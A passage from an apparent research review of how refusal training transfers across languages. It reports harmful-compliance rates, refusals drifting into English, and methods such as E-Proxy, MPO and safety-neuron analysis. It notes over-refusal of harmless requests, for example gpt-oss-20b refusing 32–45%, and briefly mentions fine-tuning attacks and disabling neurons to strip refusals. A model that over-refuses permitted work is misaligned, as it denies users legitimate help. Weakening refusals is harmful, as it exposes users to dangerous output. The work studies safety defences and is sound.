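| Language | Trained and tested in this language | Trained in English, tested in this language | Trained in this language, tested in the other 11 |
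|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| German | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Czech | 1.2 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Spanish | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Italian | 4.7 | 2.9 | 11.4 |
| Slovenian | 1.6 | 2.1 | 11.6 |
| Slovak | 5.0 | 3.6 | 11.7 |
| Portuguese | 4.9 | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 6.2 | 22.0 |

English examples carried over to other languages better than examples in any other language did. For seven of the 11 other languages, they worked better than the same number of examples in that language. Portuguese is the clearest case, with a rate of 0.4% after English training and 4.9% after Portuguese training.

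The effect of safety training seems to depend on how well the model knows the language of the examples. Latvian training transferred worst and was also the least effective in its own language. The copy trained on Latvian still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that English safety data mainly teaches a model to react to English words, which predicts that English examples should do little for Latvian and Latvian examples should do much more.

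One reason for caution is that all 12 languages use the Latin alphabet and share some vocabulary, so a word-based shortcut learned in English could partly work in the others. Far fewer of the words it relies on would appear in Amharic or Thai.

Equal numbers of examples don't guarantee equal quality either. A researcher checked 100 examples per language, using English translations, and judged the supposedly harmful answer dangerous in 96 of the Polish examples and 93 of the English, but in only 63 each of the French and Latvian and 57 of the German. A pair in which both answers are safe teaches a model less about refusing. These differences in quality can't explain the whole ranking, since French and German came second and third.

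Transfer was sometimes better between related languages. Safety training in Spanish reduced the rate of harmful answers in Portuguese to about 2%, and training in Portuguese did the same for Spanish. But after training in Lithuanian, 13.8% of answers were still harmful in Latvian, its closest relative in the set, compared with 12.3% in Slovak.

### Refusals in the wrong language

Many of the 8B models' refusals weren't in the language of the request. After English-only training, language consistency, the share of answers written in the language of the prompt, fell from 73.8% to 23.4% for Slovak requests, from 82.1% to 40.8% for Czech, and from 88.1% to 44.6% for German. The other answers were presumably mostly in English, although a program that identifies languages could also confuse Slovak with Czech.

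Training examples in other languages had the same effect as English examples, or a worse one. The copy trained only on German answered only 17.0% of German requests in German. With the balanced mix, the share of answers to French requests that were in French fell from 97.9% to 22.3%.

DPO may explain this, because the quantity it maximizes can increase even when both the preferred and the rejected answer become less likely. Suppose a German refusal becomes half as likely and the harmful German answer a hundredth as likely. The quantity then rises by log(0.5) − log(0.01), or about 3.9. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and a refusal in English is a likely candidate for a model that Meta had trained to refuse.

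Whatever the cause, the drift towards English seems to have made the 8B models safer. The table shows, in percent, how six of the copies handled the Slovak requests.

| Trained in | Answers in Slovak | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| German | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| English | 23.4 | 3.6 |
| Slovak | 48.1 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 23.7 |
| Italian | 78.6 | 25.3 |

The copies that kept answering in Slovak tended to give more harmful answers. The copies trained on Lithuanian and on Latvian were exceptions, since they rarely answered in Slovak but still gave harmful answers to 12% and 18% of the requests, respectively. The researchers note that forcing a small model to stay in the language of the prompt can make it less safe.

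This might also explain the strange difference between the two model sizes. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the request, so it had to refuse Slovenian requests in Slovenian, and after English-only training it often failed to. The 8B model could switch to English. But the models may differ in more than size, because the 8B starting point that the paper links to is a community model, NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, which differs from Meta's chat model in more than the removal of refusal.

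OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an extreme case of replying in English to requests in other languages. It gave harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the RefusEU requests in every language, the best result among seven open models. But it replied in German to only about 1% of the German requests. Outside English, Czech had the highest rate of replies in the language of the request, at 24%. The model nearly always replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

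A model can learn a single English refusal and apply it to harmful requests in a dozen languages. An English refusal protects a Slovak speaker who knows no English as well as a refusal in Slovak would, but it gives them no explanation or pointer to help that they can understand, which matters if the request was about suicide. The safety of gpt-oss-20b also comes with over-refusal. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, it refused 32% of the harmless requests in one set and 45% in the other, more than any other leading open model they compared.

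### Languages that were not in the training data

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on far more languages. They expanded 2,000 harmful English requests into safety data in 44 languages, including English, and mixed this with a large amount of general instruction data. Harmless requests outnumbered harmful ones, and many had nearly the same wording as harmful ones. In the toy model, such requests help separate meaning from trigger words. After supervised fine-tuning, they used DPO on answers that the models had produced themselves.

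The tests covered 60 languages, 16 of which were absent from the safety data. The table shows the average percentage of harmful answers to translated requests before and after both stages of training. English is not included.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 untrained languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

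The untrained languages improved nearly as much as the trained ones. With no safety examples in either language, Llama 3.1's harmful answers fell from 8.7% to 3.6% in Hausa and from 22.8% to 1.5% in Urdu. Shen and colleagues had made little progress in these and other languages with Llama 2. The difference probably comes mostly from the models, since Llama 3.1 is newer and Meta had already trained this version to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

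Many of the 16 languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Catalan and Galician are similar to Spanish and Portuguese. But in Apertus, harmful answers to Zulu requests fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and those to Hausa requests from 11.1% to 6.9%. In Yoruba, which was in the training data, they fell from 26.7% to 1.2%. Zulu also had the highest remaining rate of any language in Llama, at 6.4%. Safety data in the language itself may therefore still make a considerable difference for some languages.

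Including a language didn't always help, though. Amharic was in the training data, yet Olmo's harmful-answer rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. This may be because Olmo wrote Amharic so poorly before the training that few of its answers could count as harmful.

Neuwinger and colleagues take the results for untrained languages as evidence that the models learned a general habit of refusing. That seems right for most of them. But the study compares models with and without the whole multilingual package, so it can't show that 44 languages were necessary. English examples alone might have transferred just as far, given how well they did in RefusEU.

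They also tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on RefusEU. On MultiJail, the set of requests in ten languages, it gave almost no harmful answers, even in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which aren't in RefusEU. Meta's original model gave harmful answers 4.3% of the time in those three languages. The safety training may have transferred from European languages to Javanese, or the model may now refuse almost anything. Only testing it on harmless requests in Javanese would show which.

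### What the training did to harmless requests

Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal in the models they trained. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused at each stage.

| Model | Language of the requests | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | English | 20.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Apertus 8B | Other languages | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
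| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Other languages | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | English | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Other languages | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made all three models refuse more harmless requests in languages other than English. DPO then reversed most of the increase in Llama and all of it in Apertus. The effect of preference tuning on over-refusal depends mainly on what the pairs contain. Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, 53,184 were about harmless requests, with a helpful answer preferred and a refusal rejected. In RefusEU, the refusal was always the preferred answer, so DPO trained models towards refusal instead.

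Olmo is the most informative of the three. Its over-refusal in English didn't change, but in other languages it was seven times as high after both stages as before. Its harmful-answer rate outside English fell from 21.5% to 2.9% over the same period. Because its pretraining web text was English, Olmo probably reads most other languages poorly, and it may simply have learned to refuse more of everything in them. The drop in harmful answers would then say little about a lack of safety data in those languages. (For Apertus, which read more languages in pretraining, both error rates fell.)

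These over-refusal rates include partial refusals. When Neuwinger and colleagues had a second judge model count only full refusals by Apertus and Llama, most of the increase after supervised fine-tuning disappeared. The results can also depend on the test. On OR-Bench, a general English over-refusal test, Llama's rate rose from 4.6% to 24.8% over the whole training, although their judge model classified about a fifth of those requests as deserving a refusal. Llama also got worse at other tasks, and its score on school maths problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%.

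The main result for harmful requests is more robust. Two judge models from another developer rated fewer answers as harmful overall, but their ratings also showed a large fall in harmful answers for both Apertus and Llama.

### Which examples are worth adding

Sets of safety examples can differ in how much a particular model can still learn from them, as well as in size and language. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, studied this without varying the language. They sorted harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal, and fine-tuned the model on each group separately. In all three models they tried, fine-tuning on the requests the model had been answering produced the safer result.

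They then developed a way to rank safety examples by how far the model's own answer falls short of a refusal, as measured from its internal activations. They tested it in fine-tuning for seven ordinary tasks, which tends to erode refusals. When safety examples made up 1% of the data, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 59.2% of the time on average with randomly chosen examples and 13.7% with examples chosen by the ranking.

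This suggests another explanation for any experiment in which non-English refusals help. If a model already refuses nearly every harmful request in English, training on more English refusals will change little, while most Zulu refusals will correct a mistake. The Zulu examples would then help more even if the language itself made no difference. A fair comparison would compare them with refusals of English requests that the model also gets wrong, such as harmful requests in bland wording.

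The topic of the examples also matters. In experiments with Aya 23, Aakanksha and colleagues separated general harms, which people recognise anywhere, from local harms, which depend on a culture or its history. One local example is a Filipino request for reasons why an indigenous group shouldn't get an education. Training only on local harms reduced harmful answers about general ones by 77.8%, more than training on general harms did. Safety data written by native speakers often covers new topics as well as using another language, so it could help for either reason.

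Adding a language to the safety data can also fail to help. Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, compared English-only with bilingual supervised fine-tuning for English and Italian, using small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Most of the models were less safe in Italian before fine-tuning. English-only training sometimes failed to improve their Italian answers and made some models worse. But bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other remedies, while changing the instructions in the prompt generally worked.

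Italian is also one of the languages in which RefusEU's English examples worked better than examples in the language itself. The 8B model gave harmful answers to 2.9% of the Italian requests after English training and 4.7% after Italian training. Developers with the budget to collect Italian refusals should therefore test whether they work better than the same number of additional English ones.

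## What ordinary fine-tuning in one language changes in others

The previous experiments all used training sets meant to make models safer, but most fine-tuning has other aims. Companies train models to answer customers, solve maths problems or use software tools, often with examples in one language and no refusals. Such training shows how far a change made in one language spreads when nobody is trying to teach the model about harm. It can add skills in other languages, but also weaken refusals the model had already learned.

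### Learning to follow instructions

After pretraining, a model asked for a soup recipe may continue the text, perhaps with a request for a bread recipe. Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on general requests and answers, teaches it to reply instead. Around the start of 2024, three teams studied how many languages these training examples need to cover.

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages, each in a single language. They used 4,640 English examples and machine translations of them into 11 other languages. A larger PaLM 2 model compared each copy's answers with those of a copy trained in the test language, so a score of 50 meant the two were equally good. Training in any one language improved answers in the others. The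 copy trained on English did best. The copy trained on Hindi did worst on average, but still scored above 30 in nine of the 11 other languages.

Replacing 1% of the English examples, about 40, with examples spread over the 11 other languages raised scores in those languages substantially. Using only five of the other languages also raised scores in the six left out. Dividing a fixed number of examples among up to four languages brought the average score for left-out languages close to 50, and adding more languages raised it little further.

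In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, whose pretraining text was over 90% English. They began with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. Answers in high- and medium-resource languages became much more helpful with the first added language and stopped improving after the second. Answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic remained mostly nonsense however many languages were added. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning in two or three languages is both necessary and sufficient for these gains.

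The second language may have mainly taught Llama to reply in the language of the question. Kew and colleagues gave the lowest helpfulness score to any answer in the wrong language, regardless of its content. On tests where the model only had to pick an option, adding languages made almost no difference.

In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) found that instruction tuning in English alone could be enough for a model to follow instructions in other languages. They trained Llama 2 13B on 15,000 English examples. Fluent speakers then rated the helpfulness of its answers from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.77 in English and 1.35 across French, Portuguese and Russian. Much of the difference came from factual errors, and the model rarely answered in the wrong language.

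Two changes spoiled this result. With only 1,000 English examples, helpfulness was still 1.60 in English but fell to 0.94 in the other languages, where the model often answered incoherently or in the wrong language. Making the training steps ten times as large also led it to answer in the wrong language. Chirkova and Nikoulina call this overfitting to English, but the model still handled new English requests well, so the problem is closer to a shortcut than to overfitting in the textbook sense. The same problem may explain why Kew and colleagues needed a second language, since by a rough count their training went through a small English set 40 times.

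### What later studies changed

The finding that a few hundred examples are enough has held up for general requests but not for every skill. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, kept 10,000 English examples fixed and added up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. In the smaller of their two Aya 23 models, instruction following levelled off after about 400 examples per language, while maths needed roughly 13 times as many. The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, did almost as well with English alone. In most single-task runs, the models did worse in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were not in the training data, than in the four added languages, however much data the researchers used. That gap was smaller in the larger model for instruction following and maths.

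The limit of two or three languages has less support. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 22 language mixes, once for maths and once for calling software functions, for 220 runs in total. Adding one language to English beat English-only training in 87.5% of comparisons when the test was in the added language, 74.4% when it was in a third language, and 75% when it was in English. Accuracy generally rose or held steady as languages were added, up to ten, except in the smallest model on function calls.

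Each new language added a full translated copy of the examples, so the larger mixes also contained more data, as in RefusEU. Extra training time is a less likely explanation here, because Dhaliwal and colleagues let every run continue for up to six passes and kept the best version.

When the total amount of training is fixed, adding languages seems to help only up to a point. Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, tuned the multilingual model BLOOM on 1 to 52 languages and found that using more languages helped. *No Optimal Language Set Exists for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that BLOOM-7B's performance peaked at 13 or 14 languages and then declined.

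Pretraining also limits how much any mix of fine-tuning languages can help. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose between fixed options, such as which tool to use. After English-only fine-tuning, Qwen3.8 was 19.6 points less accurate in Tamil than in English, and the gap for Gemma 4 was 4.6 points. Replacing 8,000 of the 24,000 training examples with Tamil ones cut Qwen's gap to 11.9 points but didn't help Gemma. Most of Qwen's improvement came from the first 2,000 Tamil examples.

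### Why answering might spread more easily than refusing

Instruction tuning adds little because pretraining already gives a model much of the ability to match answers to requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on 1,030 answers with the requests removed. A judge model preferred its answers to those of a normally tuned copy 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Without any fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B won 2.4% of the time. A model trained only on poems could also write recipes and biographies when asked, and it won about 23% of the time.

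Hewitt and colleagues also got a model to follow instructions without any training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules gradually made the model more likely to stop, discouraged repetition, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules, the model won 24.4% of the time. The experiments were in English, but none of the rules depends on what the user asked, so their effect should carry over easily to requests in other languages, as long as the model can read them.

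Refusal can't work this way, because a useful model has to refuse some requests and answer others. In the toy model, training that makes the model more willing to answer in general raises the threshold t, which is the same for every language. Learning which requests to refuse means changing the weights a and b, but b is the weight on English trigger wording, so changing it has no effect on a request in Zulu.

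Some of the transfer in RefusEU may have been of the easier kind. Without harmless requests in the training data, a model could have fit the data just by lowering t, and a general readiness to refuse should spread across languages as easily as a readiness to answer.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

In ordinary fine-tuning data, every request gets an answer, so training on it might push a model towards answering harmful requests too. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how this depends on the language. They generated 1,000 ordinary English requests with answers, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

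Hawkins and colleagues used these sets to train six chat models that already refused some harmful requests: Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, and Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In the main experiment, they trained each model for one pass through one language's data. They repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged the results.

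They tested each model on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of its training data. Native speakers corrected the translated requests. A program translated non-English answers back into English, and a judge model labelled the answers. The table shows the smallest models' compliance rates in percent. For models trained on English data, the two tests are the same because both are in English.

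| Model | Trained in | English test, before | English test, after | Test in training language, before | Test in training language, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
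| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

Training Gemma and Llama on a thousand harmless Hindi examples weakened their English refusals more than training them on a thousand harmless English ones. Qwen changed in the opposite direction, but it probably didn't become safer, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests after training. It seems to have become worse at answering anything.

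The same problem affects the "before" columns. All three models complied less often in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, the reverse of the usual language gap. If an incoherent answer doesn't count as compliance, some of the increase after fine-tuning could come from better Portuguese instead of weaker refusals, as Hawkins and colleagues note. In the two smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the training language also rose more when that language was high-resource, which may be because the models still wrote low-resource languages too badly to comply.

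Gemma 3 4B changed less overall, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Improved ability in Portuguese is a less convincing explanation here, since the model is larger and Portuguese has plenty of training data. Gemma's compliance in English hardly changed after English training and generally fell after training in the other languages. In Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, compliance in English rose after training in any of the nine languages, but compliance in the training language rose for only about half of them.

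Training still weakened refusals when the effect of the added weights was scaled down to a quarter. In a small follow-up with English and Hindi data, Llama 3.1 8B also complied more in English after training, while Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters complied less. Translation errors can't explain most of the differences, because native speakers judged at most 2% of sampled translations inaccurate in every language except Irish, at 17%.

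A 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, also suggests that training on harmless data can weaken refusals, in this case data in new or invented languages. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) describes how deliberately harmful fine-tuning in one language can weaken refusals in others as well.

### Why an English test would miss the damage

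A company adapting Gemma 3 4B for customers in Brazil might train it on Portuguese conversations and then run a standard English safety test. The results would probably be the same as before or slightly better, even though the model had become four times as likely to comply with harmful requests from those customers. Testing an English-trained copy first wouldn't reveal the problem, because English training had almost no effect on this model's refusals.

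Even a change that is the same in every language can be hard to see in English. Suppose harmless training raises the toy model's threshold from 3 to 4, with both weights still at 3. Compliance with harmful English requests rises from 5% to 12%, but compliance with translations the model fully understands rises from 50% to 73%. The increase is larger for the translations because they start right at the threshold, while the English requests start well above it.

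A shared threshold can't explain the Gemma 3 4B results, though, because raising or lowering it would move compliance in the same direction in both languages. The training must have changed something specific to Portuguese or to non-English languages.

General ability scores cannot replace safety tests in each language. Across the six models, Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in a knowledge test and changes in compliance. How far training moved a model's harmfulness direction did not consistently predict compliance either. English training moved it the most in five of the six models, although compliance often stayed close to its original level. Smaller shifts went with more compliance in the Llama models and with more refusals in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. Each of these relationships rests on only nine training languages.

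Hawkins and colleagues tested each model only in English and its training language. The company in Brazil therefore can't learn from their results how Portuguese training affects refusals in Spanish, which some of its customers may write in.

### Skills and damage spread unevenly

A skill learned in English usually helps in other languages, at least those the model knows reasonably well, but damage is less predictable. Du and colleagues observed both when they added English examples of four tasks to Qwen3.8's training data, which contained no Tamil, and tested the model in Tamil. The table gives its accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

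| Task in Tamil | Without English examples of the task | With English examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.7 | 84.3 |
| Deciding when to use a tool | 70.7 | 91.3 |
| Judging whether a passage is relevant | 93.7 | 67.0 |
| Recognising toxic text | 52.7 | 50.2 |

Fine-tuning on English examples greatly improved maths and tool use in Tamil. For judging relevance, it cut Tamil accuracy by about 27 points, while English accuracy changed by no more than three points. Replacing 2,000 of the English examples with Tamil examples of other tasks recovered only about five points, which is within the variation between runs. The toxicity results don't show whether judgements of harm transfer, since training on those examples didn't improve accuracy in English either.

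The relevance result is the clearest case so far of English training data creating a language gap. Qwen3.8 judged relevance well in Tamil before the fine-tuning, so poor understanding of Tamil can't explain the drop. The English examples may have replaced a rule that worked in both languages with one that depends on English cues, much as the trigger-word account proposes for refusal. Du and colleagues didn't investigate the cause and used at most 100 test items per task and language. Judging relevance is also a different task from refusing, but both require the model to distinguish one kind of input from another, and English examples can teach it to do this in a way that works only in English.

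The fine-tuning results suggest that languages share part of the refusal mechanism. Hindi training raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English from 30.2% to 76.8%, so refusal can't be entirely separate in each language. But Portuguese training made Gemma 3 4B less safe in Portuguese and not in English, which should not have happened if refusal were entirely shared. Wang and colleagues' finding that one refusal direction works across many languages is compatible with both results if something specific to each language determines how strongly a request activates that direction or how the answer begins.

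Fine-tuning in one language may change how the model opens its answers in that language. Training on a thousand helpful answers in Portuguese makes helpful Portuguese openings more likely, without necessarily affecting the English words "I cannot". If that is what happened to Gemma 3 4B, it should still refuse a harmful Portuguese request when the user asks for the answer in English. This doesn't fully explain the smaller Gemma, whose English refusals collapsed after training in almost every language. Its refusals may have been too weak to survive any training that encouraged answering.

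## Training methods that carry English refusals into other languages

Since 2025, several teams have proposed training methods that use a model's English refusals as a guide for other languages. Some change the language of the refusals or the margin by which the model prefers them. Others train only a small set of neurons. Because each method changes something different, the results also hint at where refusal goes wrong. Most of the evidence comes from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and machine-translated training data.

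### English requests with refusals in other languages

If a model has mainly learned an English refusal opening, the language of the answer should matter more than the language of the request. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, tested this on two chat models with the MultiJail requests. They varied the two languages separately by adding instructions such as "Please answer in Javanese". The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese).

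| Language of the request | Language of the answer | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Low-resource | 18.8 | 28.0 |
| English | Low-resource | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| Low-resource | English | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Writing the request in English helped only a little, while asking for an English answer prevented most of the harm. Poor understanding of the request can't explain the middle row, because these models read English well.

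The way Zhang and colleagues filtered requests probably exaggerates the pattern. They kept only the requests for which the model used the instructed language in all three conditions. If a model was asked in English for a Javanese answer and refused in English, they dropped the request. This removes refusals from the middle row in particular. The low rates in the bottom row don't have this problem, though some could reflect English answers from a model that had misread the request.

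Their training method, E-Proxy, follows from this result. They took 50 harmful English requests, put "Please answer in" and the name of a language in front of each, and paired them with a fixed refusal in that language. Doing this for ten languages produced 500 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The Javanese examples, for instance, paired English requests with Javanese refusals, so this training included no harmful requests written in Javanese.

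The next table compares E-Proxy with two other ways of arranging the languages, all on Llama 3 8B. Accuracy is the percentage of four-option multiple-choice exam questions answered correctly.

| Training examples | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 47.0 |
| English requests, translated refusals (E-Proxy) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 61.0 | 44.2 |
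| Translated requests, English refusals | 0.32 | 1.69 | 57.0 | 19.2 |
| Translated requests, translated refusals | 0.24 | 2.01 | 56.0 | 25.2 |

After E-Proxy training, Llama gave a harmful answer to about one of the 945 requests in low-resource languages, down from about 237. Refusals learned from English requests evidently carried over to Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which suggests that the model can recognise harm in more than English words.

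But every other arrangement also nearly eliminated harmful answers, so E-Proxy's success doesn't show that weak refusal openings had caused the gap. The arrangements differ much more in their side effects. Training on translated requests lowered accuracy on exam questions outside English to chance or below, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to models refusing regardless of the input. None of the 500 training examples paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. E-Proxy may have done less damage because all its examples contained English requests, so any over-refusal would occur mainly in English, where the model's existing habits were strongest. Exam questions are also a lenient test of over-refusal.

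### Matching the English margin

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, start from the probabilities that a model gives to a refusal and to a harmful answer. Write x for the request, y⁺ for the refusal, y⁻ for the harmful answer, and |y| for the number of tokens in an answer. They call the following quantity the reward gap:

G = log π(y⁺|x) / |y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x) / |y⁻|.

Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and Bengali text often breaks into more tokens than English. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English. Since e^1.58 is about 4.9, a typical token of the refusal was nearly five times as probable as a typical token of the harmful answer. In Bengali the gap was 0.04, which makes the two almost equally probable. (Some of this difference may come from wording, because the English refusals were the model's own and the Bengali ones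 were Google's translations of them.)

DPO always rewards a larger margin. MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, instead sets a target for each request, which is the gap that a frozen copy of the model has for the same request in English. Training minimises

(β·G − G₀)² + |h − h₀|²,

where G is the gap in the other language, G₀ is the frozen copy's English gap, and β is a constant, set to 1 for Llama. The second term keeps the model's activations on English prompts, h, close to those of the frozen copy, h₀, so that English abilities don't suffer.

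Zhao and colleagues used 100 English pairs and their translations into six languages. The table shows Llama's compliance rates on MultiJail as percentages. The researchers counted irrelevant answers as failures to refuse.

| | English | Arabic | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap before training | 1.58 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Compliance before training | 14.6 | 16.8 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
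| After DPO on the same data | 6.4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| After MPO | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

In Swahili, DPO barely changed compliance, while MPO cut it by more than two thirds. Scores for knowledge, maths and conversation stayed about the same after MPO, but these scores are a poor measure of over-refusal.

MPO did far less for Qwen2.5-7B, whose compliance in Swahili fell only from 98.1% to 92.4%. A judge model scored Qwen's ordinary conversations 2.4 out of 10 in Swahili and 7.8 in English, and Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen often wrote irrelevant answers in Swahili. Training on the margin between two prepared answers can't make a model refuse well in a language it can't write. Qwen's poor Swahili therefore explains the failure better than a lack of safety data does.

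#### What English contributes to the target

Zhao and colleagues interpret MPO as transferring English safety to other languages, but their control experiments suggest a simpler explanation. They replaced the English gaps with those of another language, and separately with one fixed number for every request. The table lists these runs in order of the average size of the target.

| Target for the gap | Average size | Compliance across six languages |
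|---|---|---|
| English gap for each request | 1.58 | 6.0% |
| Fixed number | 1.58 | 5.1% |
| Arabic gap for each request | 0.60 | 17.0% |
| Fixed number | 0.50 | 21.2% |
| Fixed number | 0.10 | 56.9% |
| Swahili gap for each request | 0.05 | 44.5% |
| Bengali gap for each request | 0.04 | 58.2% |

Llama's compliance rate started at 31.9%. Zhao and colleagues say that the fixed target brought limited gains, but it did slightly better than the English gaps on this test. Its conversation score was 5.17, the same as the untrained model's and slightly below the 5.25 achieved with the English gaps. Bengali is a poor reference language because its gap is nearly zero, so the training teaches the model to treat refusing and complying as about equally likely. A target of 2.0 reduced compliance to 2.1% but lowered the conversation score to 4.47. English therefore seems to help mainly by providing a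 reasonable target value.

#### A comparison with the base models

Another measurement in the same paper bears more directly on the cause of the language gap, although Zhao and colleagues included it for a different reason. For each language, they calculated the quantity that DPO maximises, using each model's base version as the frozen copy. This shows how much all the training after pretraining had moved the model towards refusals and away from harmful answers in that language.

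In Llama 3.1, the shift was 27.0 in English, 27.9 in Arabic, 32.2 in Bengali and 29.8 in Swahili. Meta's training had moved the model at least as far in Bengali as in English. If the training had taught refusals tied to English words, one would expect a larger shift in English than in the other languages. The Gemma 2 results are consistent with that, with a shift of 214.6 in English but only 80.6 in Bengali and 96.6 in Swahili.

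Zhao and colleagues conclude that this quantity is a poor guide to safety because it doesn't track compliance. It also has weaknesses for comparing languages. It sums over whole answers without correcting for length, so a language whose text splits into many tokens can get a large total from small changes. Like the per-token divergence, it would also need harmless requests as a baseline.

### Finding and disabling shared neurons

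Other researchers look for the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages, then train only those parts. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and treated each row or column of their weight matrices as a neuron. They switched neurons off and measured how much the model's output changed, averaged over 802 harmful requests and, separately, 1,000 ordinary ones. In each layer, they listed the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on harmful requests and removed any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary ones. The two lists shared over 90% of their neurons, so few remained. A language's shared safety neurons are the remaining ones that also remained in the English list.

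Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, searched the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They also excluded the neurons important for ordinary requests, but then kept only neurons with links to the next layer. They counted two neurons as linked if they tended to be active together more on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, or if resetting the first to its usual level on ordinary requests noticeably changed the second. They call a chain of linked neurons a safety pathway.

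Both teams then disabled the neurons they had found. The table shows the resulting rise in harmful answers, in percentage points, on a translated version of AdvBench.

| Disabled neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: the language's safety neurons | 36.8 | 25.9 |
| Attention: only those shared with English | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Feed-forward: the language's safety pathway | 28.9 | 50.2 |
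| Feed-forward: only the part shared with English | 21.3 | 59.1 |

Disabling the same number of random neurons changed the rates by less than three points. Refusal in other languages therefore depends on some of the same neurons as refusal in English, which fits the earlier finding that one refusal direction works across many languages.

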